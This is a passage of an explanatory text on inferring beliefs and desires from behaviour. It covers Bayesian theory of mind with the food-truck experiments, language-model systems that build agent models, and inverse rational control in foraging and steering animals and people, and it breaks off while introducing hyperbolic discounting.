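Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. One idea is that people use a rough model of how others plan to work back from actions to the beliefs and desires behind them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this with an MDP. The agent moved through a maze that it could see in full, so viewers only had to infer its goal. In 2011, Baker and colleagues replaced the MDP with a POMDP, which allows the agent to have false beliefs, and called the result *Bayesian theory of mind*.

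### The student's problem and the observer's

Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit a campus with only two parking spots. One day the Korean truck is in the near spot, the Lebanese truck is in the far spot behind a building, and the Mexican truck has not come. A student can see the Korean truck from his office, but not the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck to eat.

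People who watch this mostly conclude that he wanted Mexican food, with Korean as his second choice, and that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was behind the building. A rule that people want whatever they move towards could not produce this answer, because the Mexican truck never appears.

The POMDP's state consists of the student's position, which he always knows, and the arrangement of the trucks, which he may not. He can step in four directions, stay where he is or eat. Every action reduces his total reward by 1, and eating adds an amount that depends on the truck. He observes whatever is in his line of sight, with a small chance of missing something. The trucks don't move during the walk, so only what he sees can change his belief.

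To plan his own lunch, the student solves this POMDP once, using his own tastes. The observer has more to do:

1. List the candidate descriptions of the student. Baker and colleagues gave each truck one of seven values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 reward functions, and used a similar grid for his starting beliefs.
2. Solve the POMDP for each reward function. The policy covers every belief, so different starting beliefs need no extra planning.
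3. Replay the walk, working out from the layout of the buildings what the student could see at each step.
4. Update each candidate starting belief with those observations.
5. Find the softmax probability of each step he took, given what he would have believed at that moment, and combine these with the prior by Bayes' rule.

The student doesn't need step 3 when he plans for himself, because he already has his own observations. The observer has to reconstruct them, and will misread both his beliefs and his tastes if the reconstruction is wrong.

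### Passing one truck and coming back

A smaller version shows how the steps combine. Suppose the student values his three trucks at 10, 5 and 0, but the observer doesn't know which truck has which value. Walking round the building subtracts 2 from his reward, and walking back subtracts another 2. At the start, he gives a probability of 0.8 to one of three possibilities for the far spot (Mexican, Lebanese or empty) and 0.1 to each of the others. The observer therefore starts with 18 equally likely descriptions of the student, one for each combination of values and beliefs. The student makes softmax choices with $\alpha = 1$ and, as in Baker and colleagues' model, values each option as if he will choose perfectly afterwards.

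Under the description in which he likes Mexican best and Korean second, and expects the Mexican truck, the Korean truck is worth 5 to him. Looking round the corner is worth $-2 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 3 = 6.6$, because if the Mexican truck isn't there he can return for Korean food, worth 5 minus 2 for the walk back. He therefore goes to look with probability 0.83. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he knows the Mexican truck isn't there. Eating at the Lebanese truck is worth 0 and going back is worth 3, so he turns back with probability 0.95. The whole path has probability 0.79 under this description.

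Under most of the others it is far less likely. A student who likes Korean food best would hardly ever go to look, and one who likes Lebanese best would hardly ever turn back. Here are the observer's probabilities at each stage:

| | Before he moves | When he goes to look | When he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican best | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Likes Lebanese best | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
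| Likes Korean best | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Expected the Mexican truck | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Expected the Lebanese truck | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Expected an empty spot | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

By the time he turns back, he knows which truck is behind the building. But the observer can still infer from his turning back what he expected beforehand, because it shows which truck he was hoping to find.

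Now suppose the observer wrongly assumes that the man knew where every truck was from the start. Walking round the building to look at a truck he was going to reject is then a mistake under every description of him. The observer's probability that the man likes Korean food best rises to 0.65, and the probability that he likes Mexican best stays at 0.33.

### Comparing the model with viewers

Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched animations of this kind, which shaded the parts of the campus that the student couldn't see. A seventeenth misunderstood the instructions. Viewers rated how much the student liked each truck and, looking back, how strongly he had expected each possibility for the far spot. There were 78 scenarios, with different buildings, starting points, paths and numbers of trucks. In five of them, the student took a route that didn't make sense no matter what he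 wanted or believed.

The first analysis used the 54 scenarios in which viewers saw the whole path. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Baker and colleagues also tried a model in which the student starts with a belief but never updates it. Its correlations were 0.61 and 0.39, so leaving out what he sees on the way makes both predictions much worse.

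*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) analysed what appear to be the same ratings, this time for all 73 scenarios that made sense. It compared the POMDP with three other models. The first assumes the student knows where every truck is. The second assumes he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third has no model of his mind and predicts the ratings from whether he moves towards or away from each truck.

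They ran a second experiment online, in which 176 people had to infer where each food was sold. Three carts, in the north, west and east, sold Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food, but viewers couldn't see which cart sold which. They knew that the customer liked Afghani best and Colombian least, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart.

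In one scenario, he looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, and then goes back north to eat. He never looks east, so he can't be hoping for anything better there. The Afghani cart must be in the west but closed, because he would have eaten there if it were open. The Burmese cart must be in the north, because he would have kept looking if he hadn't yet seen it. Viewers and the model both favoured this arrangement.

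These are the correlations with viewers' average ratings in the two experiments:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full POMDP | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True beliefs assumed | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

If the model has no penalty for walking, a long detour is no evidence of a strong preference or a confident belief, so removing the penalty makes the model worse at predicting both. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true makes the model useless for predicting beliefs, as expected, and also worse at predicting desires.

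The motion cues predicted the viewers' belief ratings almost as well as the POMDP did. The motion model had an advantage because Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to the viewers' ratings, although they tested every model on scenarios left out of the fitting. Most of the motion model's predictions also fell into two clusters, with little variation inside either. Still, the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer the POMDP. The better reason is that the same POMDP, with only its noise level adjusted, also predicts desires and the locations of unseen carts. The motion model needed 48 new weights for the second experiment and still did much worse.

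### Why beliefs are harder to read than desires

People's movements often show what they want more directly than what they believe. A thirsty person reaches for a glass, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it. To infer a belief from an action, the observer usually has to work out what the person wants as well. Baker and colleagues note that infants can infer goals from actions by about five months, but show only rudimentary signs of understanding beliefs at about eighteen months.

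Baker and colleagues sorted the scenarios into seven types, by features such as whether the student went straight to the near truck or looked behind the building first. Viewers' ratings of desires depended almost entirely on the type. Their ratings of beliefs also depended on small differences in the layout, so there was more for a model to get wrong. When the ratings were averaged within each type, the correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

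The model predicted that beliefs would be more sensitive to the layout than desires, and its predictions varied three times as much within types for beliefs as for desires. It was less successful at predicting which layouts would raise or lower the ratings. After accounting for type, its predictions for individual scenarios correlated with people's belief ratings at only 0.28.

### Whether the viewers are right

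The student in the animations is a coloured triangle, so nobody can check what he really wanted. The correlations therefore measure how well the model predicts viewers' ratings, not how well viewers understand real students. The noise parameter also describes viewers' expectations, because Baker and colleagues fitted it to the ratings rather than to the movements of real people.

In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Baker calls this "explanation by rationalization". People look for the beliefs and desires that would make someone's behaviour most rational, and they can do this even when the behaviour wasn't rational. The theory doesn't claim that people solve hundreds of POMDPs in their heads. They might reach similar answers by guessing the student's desires, using those to infer his beliefs, and then revising the desires.

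Baker and colleagues (2017) suggest that viewers' inferences are probably accurate for short walks to get food, since people may well plan those efficiently. Elsewhere, people may expect too much rationality from each other, which the researchers think could be why experiments in which people choose irrationally are so surprising. A model of how people judge others should reproduce such errors, but a model meant to find out what somebody wants should avoid them. Later sections cover how people explain each other's temptations, and agents who are wrong about how the world works, not just where things are.

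### Plans that fail

We can check whether an inference is true only if we know the agent's goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared inferences with both human judgements and known goals. Its main example was a maze in which the agent wants one of three gems and each key works only once. An agent that uses its first key too early may never reach the gem it wants.

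Softmax choice explains this sort of failure badly. Suppose the agent fetches one key, heads for a door, and then goes all the way back for a second key, which it needs to reach the blue gem. An observer that assumes softmax choice can explain the walk back as a series of random mistakes, so it still gives a high probability that the agent wants the yellow gem, which can be reached with only one key.

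Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the agent's errors as errors in planning. Their agent searches ahead for a limited and random number of steps, follows the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole MDP for every goal. On the gem maze, this method took 3.3 seconds to start up, while a standard Bayesian IRL method took 55 minutes and did no better than guessing.

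Eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The new method's correlation with their judgements was 0.89. A softmax method's was only 0.51, even though the researchers gave it an unrealistic advantage by letting it use the complete paths in advance to speed up its planning.

The new method agreed better with people than the softmax method did, but three quarters of the way through a task, it did not pick the agent's true goal more often. On a separate set of efficient and inefficient paths, the new method ranked the correct gem first 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the softmax method, although it gave the correct gem a higher typical probability (0.61 compared with 0.42). In a task where the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, the new method ranked the correct word first 91% of the time and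 the softmax method did so 96% of the time.

Five people also played both games, with goals that the researchers knew. Three quarters of the way through, the new method identified the right gem on 79% of paths, compared with 33% for guessing, and the right word on 73%, compared with 20%. This is some evidence that the method can identify real people's goals, though the test included only five people and a short list of possible goals.

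### Statements about what somebody believes

So far the viewers have given ratings, but people usually talk about beliefs in sentences. "He thought the Mexican truck might be there" can be true even if he thought it unlikely, but "he was sure it was there" is true only if he gave it a probability close to 1. How sure he is about the truck is also separate from how sure an observer is about his belief. In the small example above, the observer ends up 86% confident that he gave the Mexican truck a probability of 0.8.

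*Understanding epistemic language with a language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) translates such sentences into formal conditions on an agent's beliefs. An inverse planner then estimates from the agent's movements how likely those conditions are to hold. The same method can therefore assess claims about certainty, ignorance and false belief without a separate rating scale for each.

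### Using language models to build the agent

All these methods need somebody to write down the states, actions and lines of sight by hand. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) calls this the main weakness of inverse planning, and says performance can suffer when real behaviour doesn't fit the assumptions. Researchers have used language models for part of this work since at least 2023, and in two systems from 2025 the language models also design the model of the agent.

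In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the POMDP. Their system turns the instructions given to human viewers into code for the campus and the student. It also translates the animation into the same code, one square at a time. An ordinary Bayesian program then does the planning and inference.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes the relevant hidden variables and their possible values, and it estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely a student with given beliefs and desires is to walk past the Korean truck. A program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or includes earlier time steps.

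In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The first model gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks the jug contains oat milk. When the program adds more variables to the model, the probability moves in the right direction, to 0.9. But the program chooses additions that make the answer more certain, and a more certain answer can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes misses a relevant variable.

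Both groups tested their systems on the original food-truck ratings, along with language models that answered without an explicit agent model:

| System | Input | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Images and text | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3 | Images and text | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Images and text | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| AutoToM | Captions | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Captions | 0.58 | 0.60 |
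| o3-mini-high | Captions | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | Captions | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Ying and colleagues built their system on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest model in the first group. When they kept the code the model wrote but had it answer the questions itself, the correlations fell to 0.19 for desires and 0.03 for beliefs. The improvement therefore came from the Bayesian inference, not just from a better description of the scene.

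The language models did much better when the agent could see everything. On the maze task from 2009, o3-mini-high had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgements, slightly better than AutoToM's 0.93. It seems to have done worse on the food truck task because it had trouble keeping track of what the student could see. But all the language models in these tests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do on their own.

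Ying and colleagues also changed the written rules of the gem maze but kept the same pictures. When a key could open several doors, people changed their judgements about which gem the agent wanted. The correlation with those judgements was 0.75 for Ying and colleagues' system and 0.52 for o3. The two matched people's judgements about equally well on the other four versions of the maze.

More recent systems change different parts of the procedure:

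- *MindZero* (2026) trains a model that takes in images and text to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly, because planning separately for every possible mental state is too expensive.
- *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) is about a person and a robot who build something together but see the target from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares this with what they did, so the robot needs no optimal policy for each goal.
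- *Who Knows What* (2026) concentrates on the replay step, and works out which parts of the history each agent could have seen before inferring what they believe.

Ying and colleagues score their system by how closely its judgements match people's, because they think such judgements have no correct answer to compare with. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how much a helper's inferences sped up chores in a simulated household. The helper watched another agent do a chore such as setting a table, inferred its goal, and joined in. When the helper used AutoToM to infer the goal, the pair finished 27.7% faster than the other agent did alone. With GPT-4o, the pair finished 6.8% faster, hardly better than the 6.3% from choosing a goal at random. Zhang and colleagues did not test the slower reasoning models, which took more than a minute per step.

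## Animals that forage and steer with a mistaken picture of their task

The student looking for a food truck may be wrong about where the trucks are, but he knows how his world works, including that parked trucks stay put and that a step north takes him north. An animal in a laboratory has to learn the rules of its task by trial and error and may get them wrong. It may think that food returns to an empty box sooner than it does, or that a joystick turns it more slowly than it does. Even if the animal plans well, its choices will then look poor to an experimenter who knows the real rules.

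*Inverse rational control* is a method for recovering the rules the animal has in mind. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) model the animal with a POMDP that has the right structure but possibly the wrong parameter values. They assume that the animal acts almost optimally for that POMDP, and they search for the parameter values that best explain its actions. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Xaq Pitkow defines rational behaviour as "optimal but for the wrong model".

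Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* gives the example of a hunting animal that hears many noises. If a single prey animal is making them all, the hunter should pursue one noise. If the hunter mistakenly thinks they come from many animals, it will keep scanning its surroundings, which is sensible given that belief.

The method needs two sets of parameters. The true parameters $\phi$ control what happens in the experiment, and the experimenter knows them because they designed it. The parameters $\theta$ describe the animal's *subjective model*, which is its picture of how the task works, along with how much it values food and dislikes effort. A neuroscientist wants to find the animal's $\theta$ with its errors included, whereas an engineer who found a wrong transition probability in a robot's $\theta$ would correct it.

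### Boxes that refill unseen

Wu and colleagues' forager moves between two food boxes and a resting place halfway between them. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the forager can't see inside. Each box shows one of five colours, and a redder colour means food is more likely. Pressing a button opens the box. If a piece of food adds 1 to the forager's reward, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, walking from one box to the other subtracts 0.4, and resting in the middle adds 0.2 a step.

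The forager holds a separate belief about each box. When it opens one, it either eats the food or finds none, so its belief that the box contains food drops to zero. The belief then climbs again at a rate that depends on how fast the forager thinks boxes refill. In the simulation, Wu and colleagues gave the forager these mistaken assumptions:

| | True value | Forager's assumption |
|---|---|---|
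| Chance per step that food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that it disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that it disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The two colour parameters (further apart means more informative) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |

The forager thinks that food comes and goes faster than it does, and it trusts the colours too much.

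A simpler case shows how such errors affect behaviour. Suppose there is only box 1 and it shows no colours. If food appears with probability $\gamma$ and disappears with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance that the box contains food $n$ steps after the last press is

$$b_n = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\epsilon}\Big(1-(1-\gamma-\epsilon)^n\Big)$$

| Steps since the last press | Real chance of food | Chance the forager expects |
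|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

A forager that presses every $n$ steps earns $(b_n - 0.3)/n$ per step on average. The best interval is six steps given the real chances but four given the forager's assumptions, so the forager presses every four steps and earns about 15% less than it could.

But a forager with the right assumptions would also press every four steps if each press reduced its reward by only 0.17. The interval could therefore reflect either a belief or a preference, like the woman's turn towards the noodle shop.

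### Inferring the beliefs and the rules together

In the simulation, the observer sees the same colours as the forager. If the forager followed Bayes' rule exactly, the observer could calculate its belief at every moment for any given $\theta$. But Wu and colleagues doubt that an animal keeps very precise beliefs, since it is hard to tell 70% confidence from 80%. They therefore divide each belief into a limited number of levels and let it drift at random between neighbouring levels, so the observer can only estimate the beliefs, even for a given $\theta$.

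*Expectation-maximisation* is a standard way to fit a model with hidden quantities like these. Here it works as follows:

1. Guess $\theta$ and solve the forager's POMDP for that guess. This gives a softmax probability for each action under each belief.
2. Use the recorded colours and actions to work out how probable each belief was at each moment, supposing that the guess is right.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to make the recorded actions and the changes in belief more probable, averaging over the beliefs from step 2.
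4. Repeat from step 1 until the fit stops improving.

Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the search can end at a value of $\theta$ that is best only among nearby values.

From 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method recovered parameters close to the forager's own. The remaining errors tended to offset each other. In the estimates, food appeared faster and disappeared more slowly than the forager assumed, which would lead to more presses, but each press also carried a larger penalty, which would lead to fewer. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second forager with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent about as much time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. A close match in behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that every parameter is right.

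### Steering to a target that has vanished

In a task called "catching fireflies", a monkey or a person sees a target flash briefly on the ground in virtual reality. They use a joystick to steer towards where it was and get a reward if they stop close enough. The texture of the ground keeps changing, so it provides no landmarks, but subjects can judge their speed from *optic flow*, the movement of the visual scene. To keep track of the target, they must combine this with what they expect the joystick to do.

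Suppose the target is 4 metres away and the joystick moves the subject at 1.25 metres per second, but the subject believes the speed is only 1 metre per second. Optic flow indicates the correct speed. A subject who gives equal weight to their prior belief and optic flow will estimate 1.125 metres per second, steer for 3.56 seconds and stop at 4.44 metres. A subject who ignores optic flow but believes from the start that the speed is 1.125 metres per second would stop in the same place.

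If the experimenter removes the optic flow, the first subject then relies entirely on the joystick and stops at 5 metres, while the second still stops at 4.44. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes a similar change, in which macaques steered with a fiftieth of the usual optic flow and so had to depend more on what they had learned about the joystick.

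Finding $\theta$ is harder here than in the foraging task because positions, speeds and beliefs vary continuously, and solving a new POMDP for every guess of $\theta$ would take too long. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) avoids this by training a single policy for a range of parameters. A 2020 paper with the same title, by Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, develops the method further.

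Kwon and colleagues' neural network takes a belief and a value of $\theta$ as input. The belief consists of a best estimate of position and speed and a measure of uncertainty about them. An extended Kalman filter, which is an approximate form of Bayes' rule, updates the belief. Each training episode uses a new $\theta$ drawn from the range, and reinforcement learning trains the network to choose the actions that would work best if that $\theta$ were true. After training, the observer can change $\theta$ and get the new policy immediately, whereas Rust had to solve the MDP again for every guess at Zurcher's costs.

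The observer also can't see what the subject sensed. The experimenter knows the subject's true speed, but noise in the subject's visual system may have made it seem faster or slower. Daptardar and colleagues filled in the most likely sensation at each moment. Kwon and colleagues instead drew 50 possible histories of sensations, each consistent with the recorded movements, and chose the $\theta$ that maximises

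$$\sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_t \Big[\log O_\theta(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t) + \log C_\theta(a_t;\, b_t^{(l)})\Big]$$

The first term measures how likely the sensation $o_t^{(l)}$ was, given the subject's real state $s_t$. The second measures how likely the recorded action was, given the belief $b_t^{(l)}$ the subject would have formed from those sensations. After improving $\theta$, the program draws new histories and repeats the calculation. The true transition probabilities don't appear in the formula, because they affect which states the subject reached but not how it chose its actions.

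In a one-dimensional version of the task, Daptardar and colleagues estimated how far simulated subjects thought each action moved them and how unpredictable they thought the movement was. Almost all the true values fell within the 95% confidence intervals. In the two-dimensional task, the method also reconstructed the subjects' changing beliefs about where the firefly was. Kwon and colleagues' estimates from 500 simulated trials were close to the true parameters. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

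These simulations show that the method works when the subject belongs to the family of agents the observer considers. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS thought Kwon and colleagues needed to show more. One called recovery from synthetic data a necessary but insufficient first step, and wanted to know whether the method predicted new behaviour better than simpler models.

### Monkeys and people

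*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) fitted the model to monkeys. The fit suggests that monkeys change how much they rely on their senses when the controls behave unexpectedly, and that they value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. A model that allowed only for wrong beliefs would leave this second bias unexplained, because targets to the side give the same reward.

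Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, compared 14 autistic people with 25 others. The autistic group took more curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. Each parameter differed between the groups by less than the uncertainty in its estimate, but the parameters together separated the groups better. The most useful parameter was how fast people thought the joystick turned them, followed by others, including the noise they expected in turning and the penalty they attached to moving the joystick sideways.

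It makes sense that the combination is more informative. If two errors can offset each other, as in the foraging simulation, the observer may know a combination of two parameters precisely without knowing either one well. But with at least eight parameters and only 39 people, a rule that separates these groups may work less well on new participants, and Chen and colleagues report no results for them. They also didn't independently measure how fast people thought they were turning, so a better fit can't confirm that this belief causes the curved paths.

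### Looking for the beliefs in the brain

Once the observer has found $\theta$, they can compute what the animal should believe at each moment and look for a matching signal in its brain. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) proposes checking how neural activity represents the belief (*encoding*), how that representation changes as new information arrives (*recoding*), and how it leads to an action (*decoding*). Recoding makes the test more demanding because many signals rise while an animal waits by a box, but a signal that represents the belief should also drop when the box turns out to be empty and change by the right amount when the colour changes.

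The study tested this analysis on simulated foragers with artificial neural activity. The analysis recovered the foragers' internal models and rewards, and the rules by which the neural representation changed over time. Because the data were simulated, these results are not evidence that monkeys' brains work this way.

Recordings from foraging monkeys give some support to the idea. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) let two monkeys walk between boxes 120 centimetres apart while a wireless device recorded from the prefrontal cortex, capturing 1,323 neurons or small groups of neurons over 30 sessions. Once a monkey took the food, the box refilled after a random delay that averaged 10 to 30 seconds, and the new food stayed until the monkey pressed again. A monkey that waited 10 seconds would find food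 63% of the time if the average delay was 10 seconds, and 28% of the time if it was 30.

The monkeys seemed to know that waiting helped. When a press failed after a wait of 3 to 5 seconds, they waited 10% longer before the next press than they did after a successful one. When it failed after more than 8 seconds, they waited 42% longer. They were also more likely to try the other box.

Shahidi and colleagues looked for neural signals of how long the monkey had waited and how well the current box had recently rewarded the monkey compared with the other. A compressed version of the neural activity predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true values of these variables did. We would expect this if monkeys act on their own estimates and those estimates are sometimes wrong. However, the same brain area also helps prepare actions, so the neural activity may predict better partly because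 it reflects a choice the monkey has already begun to make.

The boxes' refill rate changed without warning during a session, and the monkeys' longer waits after a failure also suggest that they were still learning it. An observer who fits one fixed $\theta$ to the whole session would get an average of several subjective models. Daptardar and colleagues suggest treating such parameters as slowly changing hidden states, so that the animal's belief about them becomes part of the POMDP.

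Eye movements also give the observer evidence about beliefs, separate from the steering itself. In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys and humans one firefly-like target and then another, and let them choose which to steer towards. Both species sometimes changed their minds, weighing the uncertainty of remembering a target against the effort of reaching it. Their gaze followed the place where the invisible target should have been, and predicted when they would change their minds.

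### Wrong physics in a game, and blurred vision in a tracking task

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where do you think you're going?*, applied the same idea to people playing a computer game in which they land a spacecraft. Somebody who keeps crashing may want to land safely but misjudge how the thrusters work. The researchers began with tasks whose goals they knew, so they could infer the players' beliefs about the physics from their mistakes. Then, whenever a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. The twelve people who tried the system played better with its help.

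The players could see everything on the screen, so an MDP was enough, whereas Wu and colleagues also had to infer beliefs about hidden states. The two studies also define success differently. An assistant succeeds if it improves people's landings, even if its estimate of their beliefs is only roughly right, while the purpose of inverse rational control is to produce the estimate itself.

Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf studied people who use a cursor to follow a randomly moving target. The cursor lags behind and wobbles, partly because people can't see the target's position exactly. They also move their hands imprecisely, save effort by not correcting small errors, and may misjudge how the target moves. Anyone who assumes that the cursor shows exactly where a person sees the target will attribute all the lag and wobble to poor eyesight. Straub and Rothkopf's 2022 method fits a model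 of an agent that includes all four factors at once. With Matthias Schultheis and Heinz Koeppl, they later extended it to tasks with nonlinear movement, including tasks in which people act partly to get a better view.

The tracking study checked its estimate of visual uncertainty against an independent measurement from a standard vision test, in which people compare two stimuli and press a button, so effort and hand control matter very little. In the five conditions with the clearest targets, the full model's estimate was 2.39 times the standard test's, compared with 3.46 times for a model of perception alone. For the faintest target, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87. *Correction: Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) reports these figures. The original paper gave ratios of 1.20 and 1.73 for the clearer targets because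 the code multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$ where it should have divided.

The full model's estimate is still closer to the standard test's, so allowing for effort and mistaken beliefs does improve the estimate. But the estimate remains more than twice as high as expected. Tracking may make vision less precise, or the estimate may still include error that doesn't come from people's eyes. Checking only how well the model fits the tracking data could not have revealed this gap.

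### Could any behaviour be rational?

Any behaviour is optimal under some wrong model. However erratic an animal's recorded movements are, it would have been right to make every one of them if it believed that food would appear only where it went, at the moment it arrived. If the observer allows beliefs like this, no behaviour can count against the assumption that the animal is rational, and we learn nothing from finding a $\theta$ that fits.

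Pitkow accepts part of this. He told Cashin-Garbutt that we cannot assume animals behave rationally, but that all their apparent irrationality might turn out to be rational under the right assumptions. He also mentions the rival view that the brain is a bag of tricks, but thinks we would still have to explain why it has those tricks and how it chooses between them.

In practice, the method allows only a small family of wrong models. The forager can misjudge how quickly a box refills, but it can't believe that its own arrival makes food appear. Daptardar and colleagues say that inferring rewards and dynamics together is ill-posed in general, but possible when the family is restricted enough. Many patterns of behaviour then don't fit any model in the family well. But the restriction risks misspecification, because the search returns the best $\theta$ in the family even when no model in it describes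 the animal. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding other false assumptions to the family where they are needed to explain the data.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the answer in a softer way. Their method chooses $\theta$ to maximise

$$\text{average of } \big[\log C_\theta(a;s) + \lambda \log T_\theta(s,a,s')\big]$$

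over the recorded steps, where $T_\theta$ is the agent's own picture of the transition probabilities. The second term rewards beliefs that predict what really happened, and a larger $\lambda$ expresses more confidence that the agent understands its world. This partly separates falsely optimistic beliefs from high rewards. Wei and colleagues wanted to learn good policies for simulated robots from expert demonstrations, and a high $\lambda$ made those policies more robust. It would be a poor choice for somebody looking for an animal's mistakes, because it pushes the answer towards a model that contains none.

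Fresh conditions are a stronger test. Consider three foragers that all press the button on box 1 every four steps. One has the mistaken beliefs described earlier. Another has the right beliefs but a press costs it only 0.17. The last presses every four steps out of habit and has no beliefs about refilling at all. Now the experimenter halves the size of the food, and gives the foragers time to notice:

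| Forager | Steps between presses, full-sized food | Steps between presses, half-sized food |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs, a press costs 0.3 | 4 | 11 |
| Right beliefs, a press costs 0.17 | 4 | 7 |
| Habit | 4 | 4 |

The observer should fit $\theta$ to the first condition and predict the second before looking at it, because fitting each condition separately would let the beliefs change to suit the data. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* reports experiments with suitable changes to the firefly task. The experimenters pushed subjects off course, altered how strongly the joystick moved them and reduced the optic flow. Monkeys and humans corrected for the pushes and adapted to the new joystick settings, which they could not have done by habitually steering for a fixed time. This is good evidence that they track their position, but it doesn't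 show which mistaken values they use in doing so.

An animal may also change its strategy without changing its beliefs. Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey that foraged among three boxes. They assumed that the monkey's model of the task was correct, computed its beliefs from that model, and looked for switches between three policies. The beliefs behaved much like timers that ran at different speeds for different boxes. The fitted policies changed over time. An observer who assumed a single policy might have attributed the resulting changes in behaviour to a false belief.

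Recent work adds other explanations to rule out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews models of *rational inattention*, in which gathering information takes effort and the observer infers how much, together with the rewards. A forager that ignores a box's colour may think the colours are uninformative, or it may know they are useful but not worth the effort of looking. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, by Nicoletti and Celani, reconstructs decision processes from behaviour without assuming anything about the animal's environment. If such a model predicted a monkey's next press much better than the best rational forager did, the monkey probably wouldn't belong to the family of rational foragers. The next section covers people who make mistakes in planning even when they know the rules.

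## People who procrastinate or give in to temptation

Fred smokes every day and wants to stop. He knows what smoking does to his health, and he has tried to quit often enough to know what the cravings are like. An observer who assumes he plans well has to conclude that he prefers smoking to quitting.

Fred is an example from the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. A false belief, like those in the last two sections, doesn't explain his smoking well, because a craving changes what he wants without giving him any information about the world. Softmax noise doesn't explain it either, because he smokes every day and may be perfectly reliable in the rest of his life. An observer could predict his smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

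### Rewards that shrink with delay

Most people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, a good number of them take the \$100. *Hyperbolic discounting* accounts for this by multiplying a reward $d$ days away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

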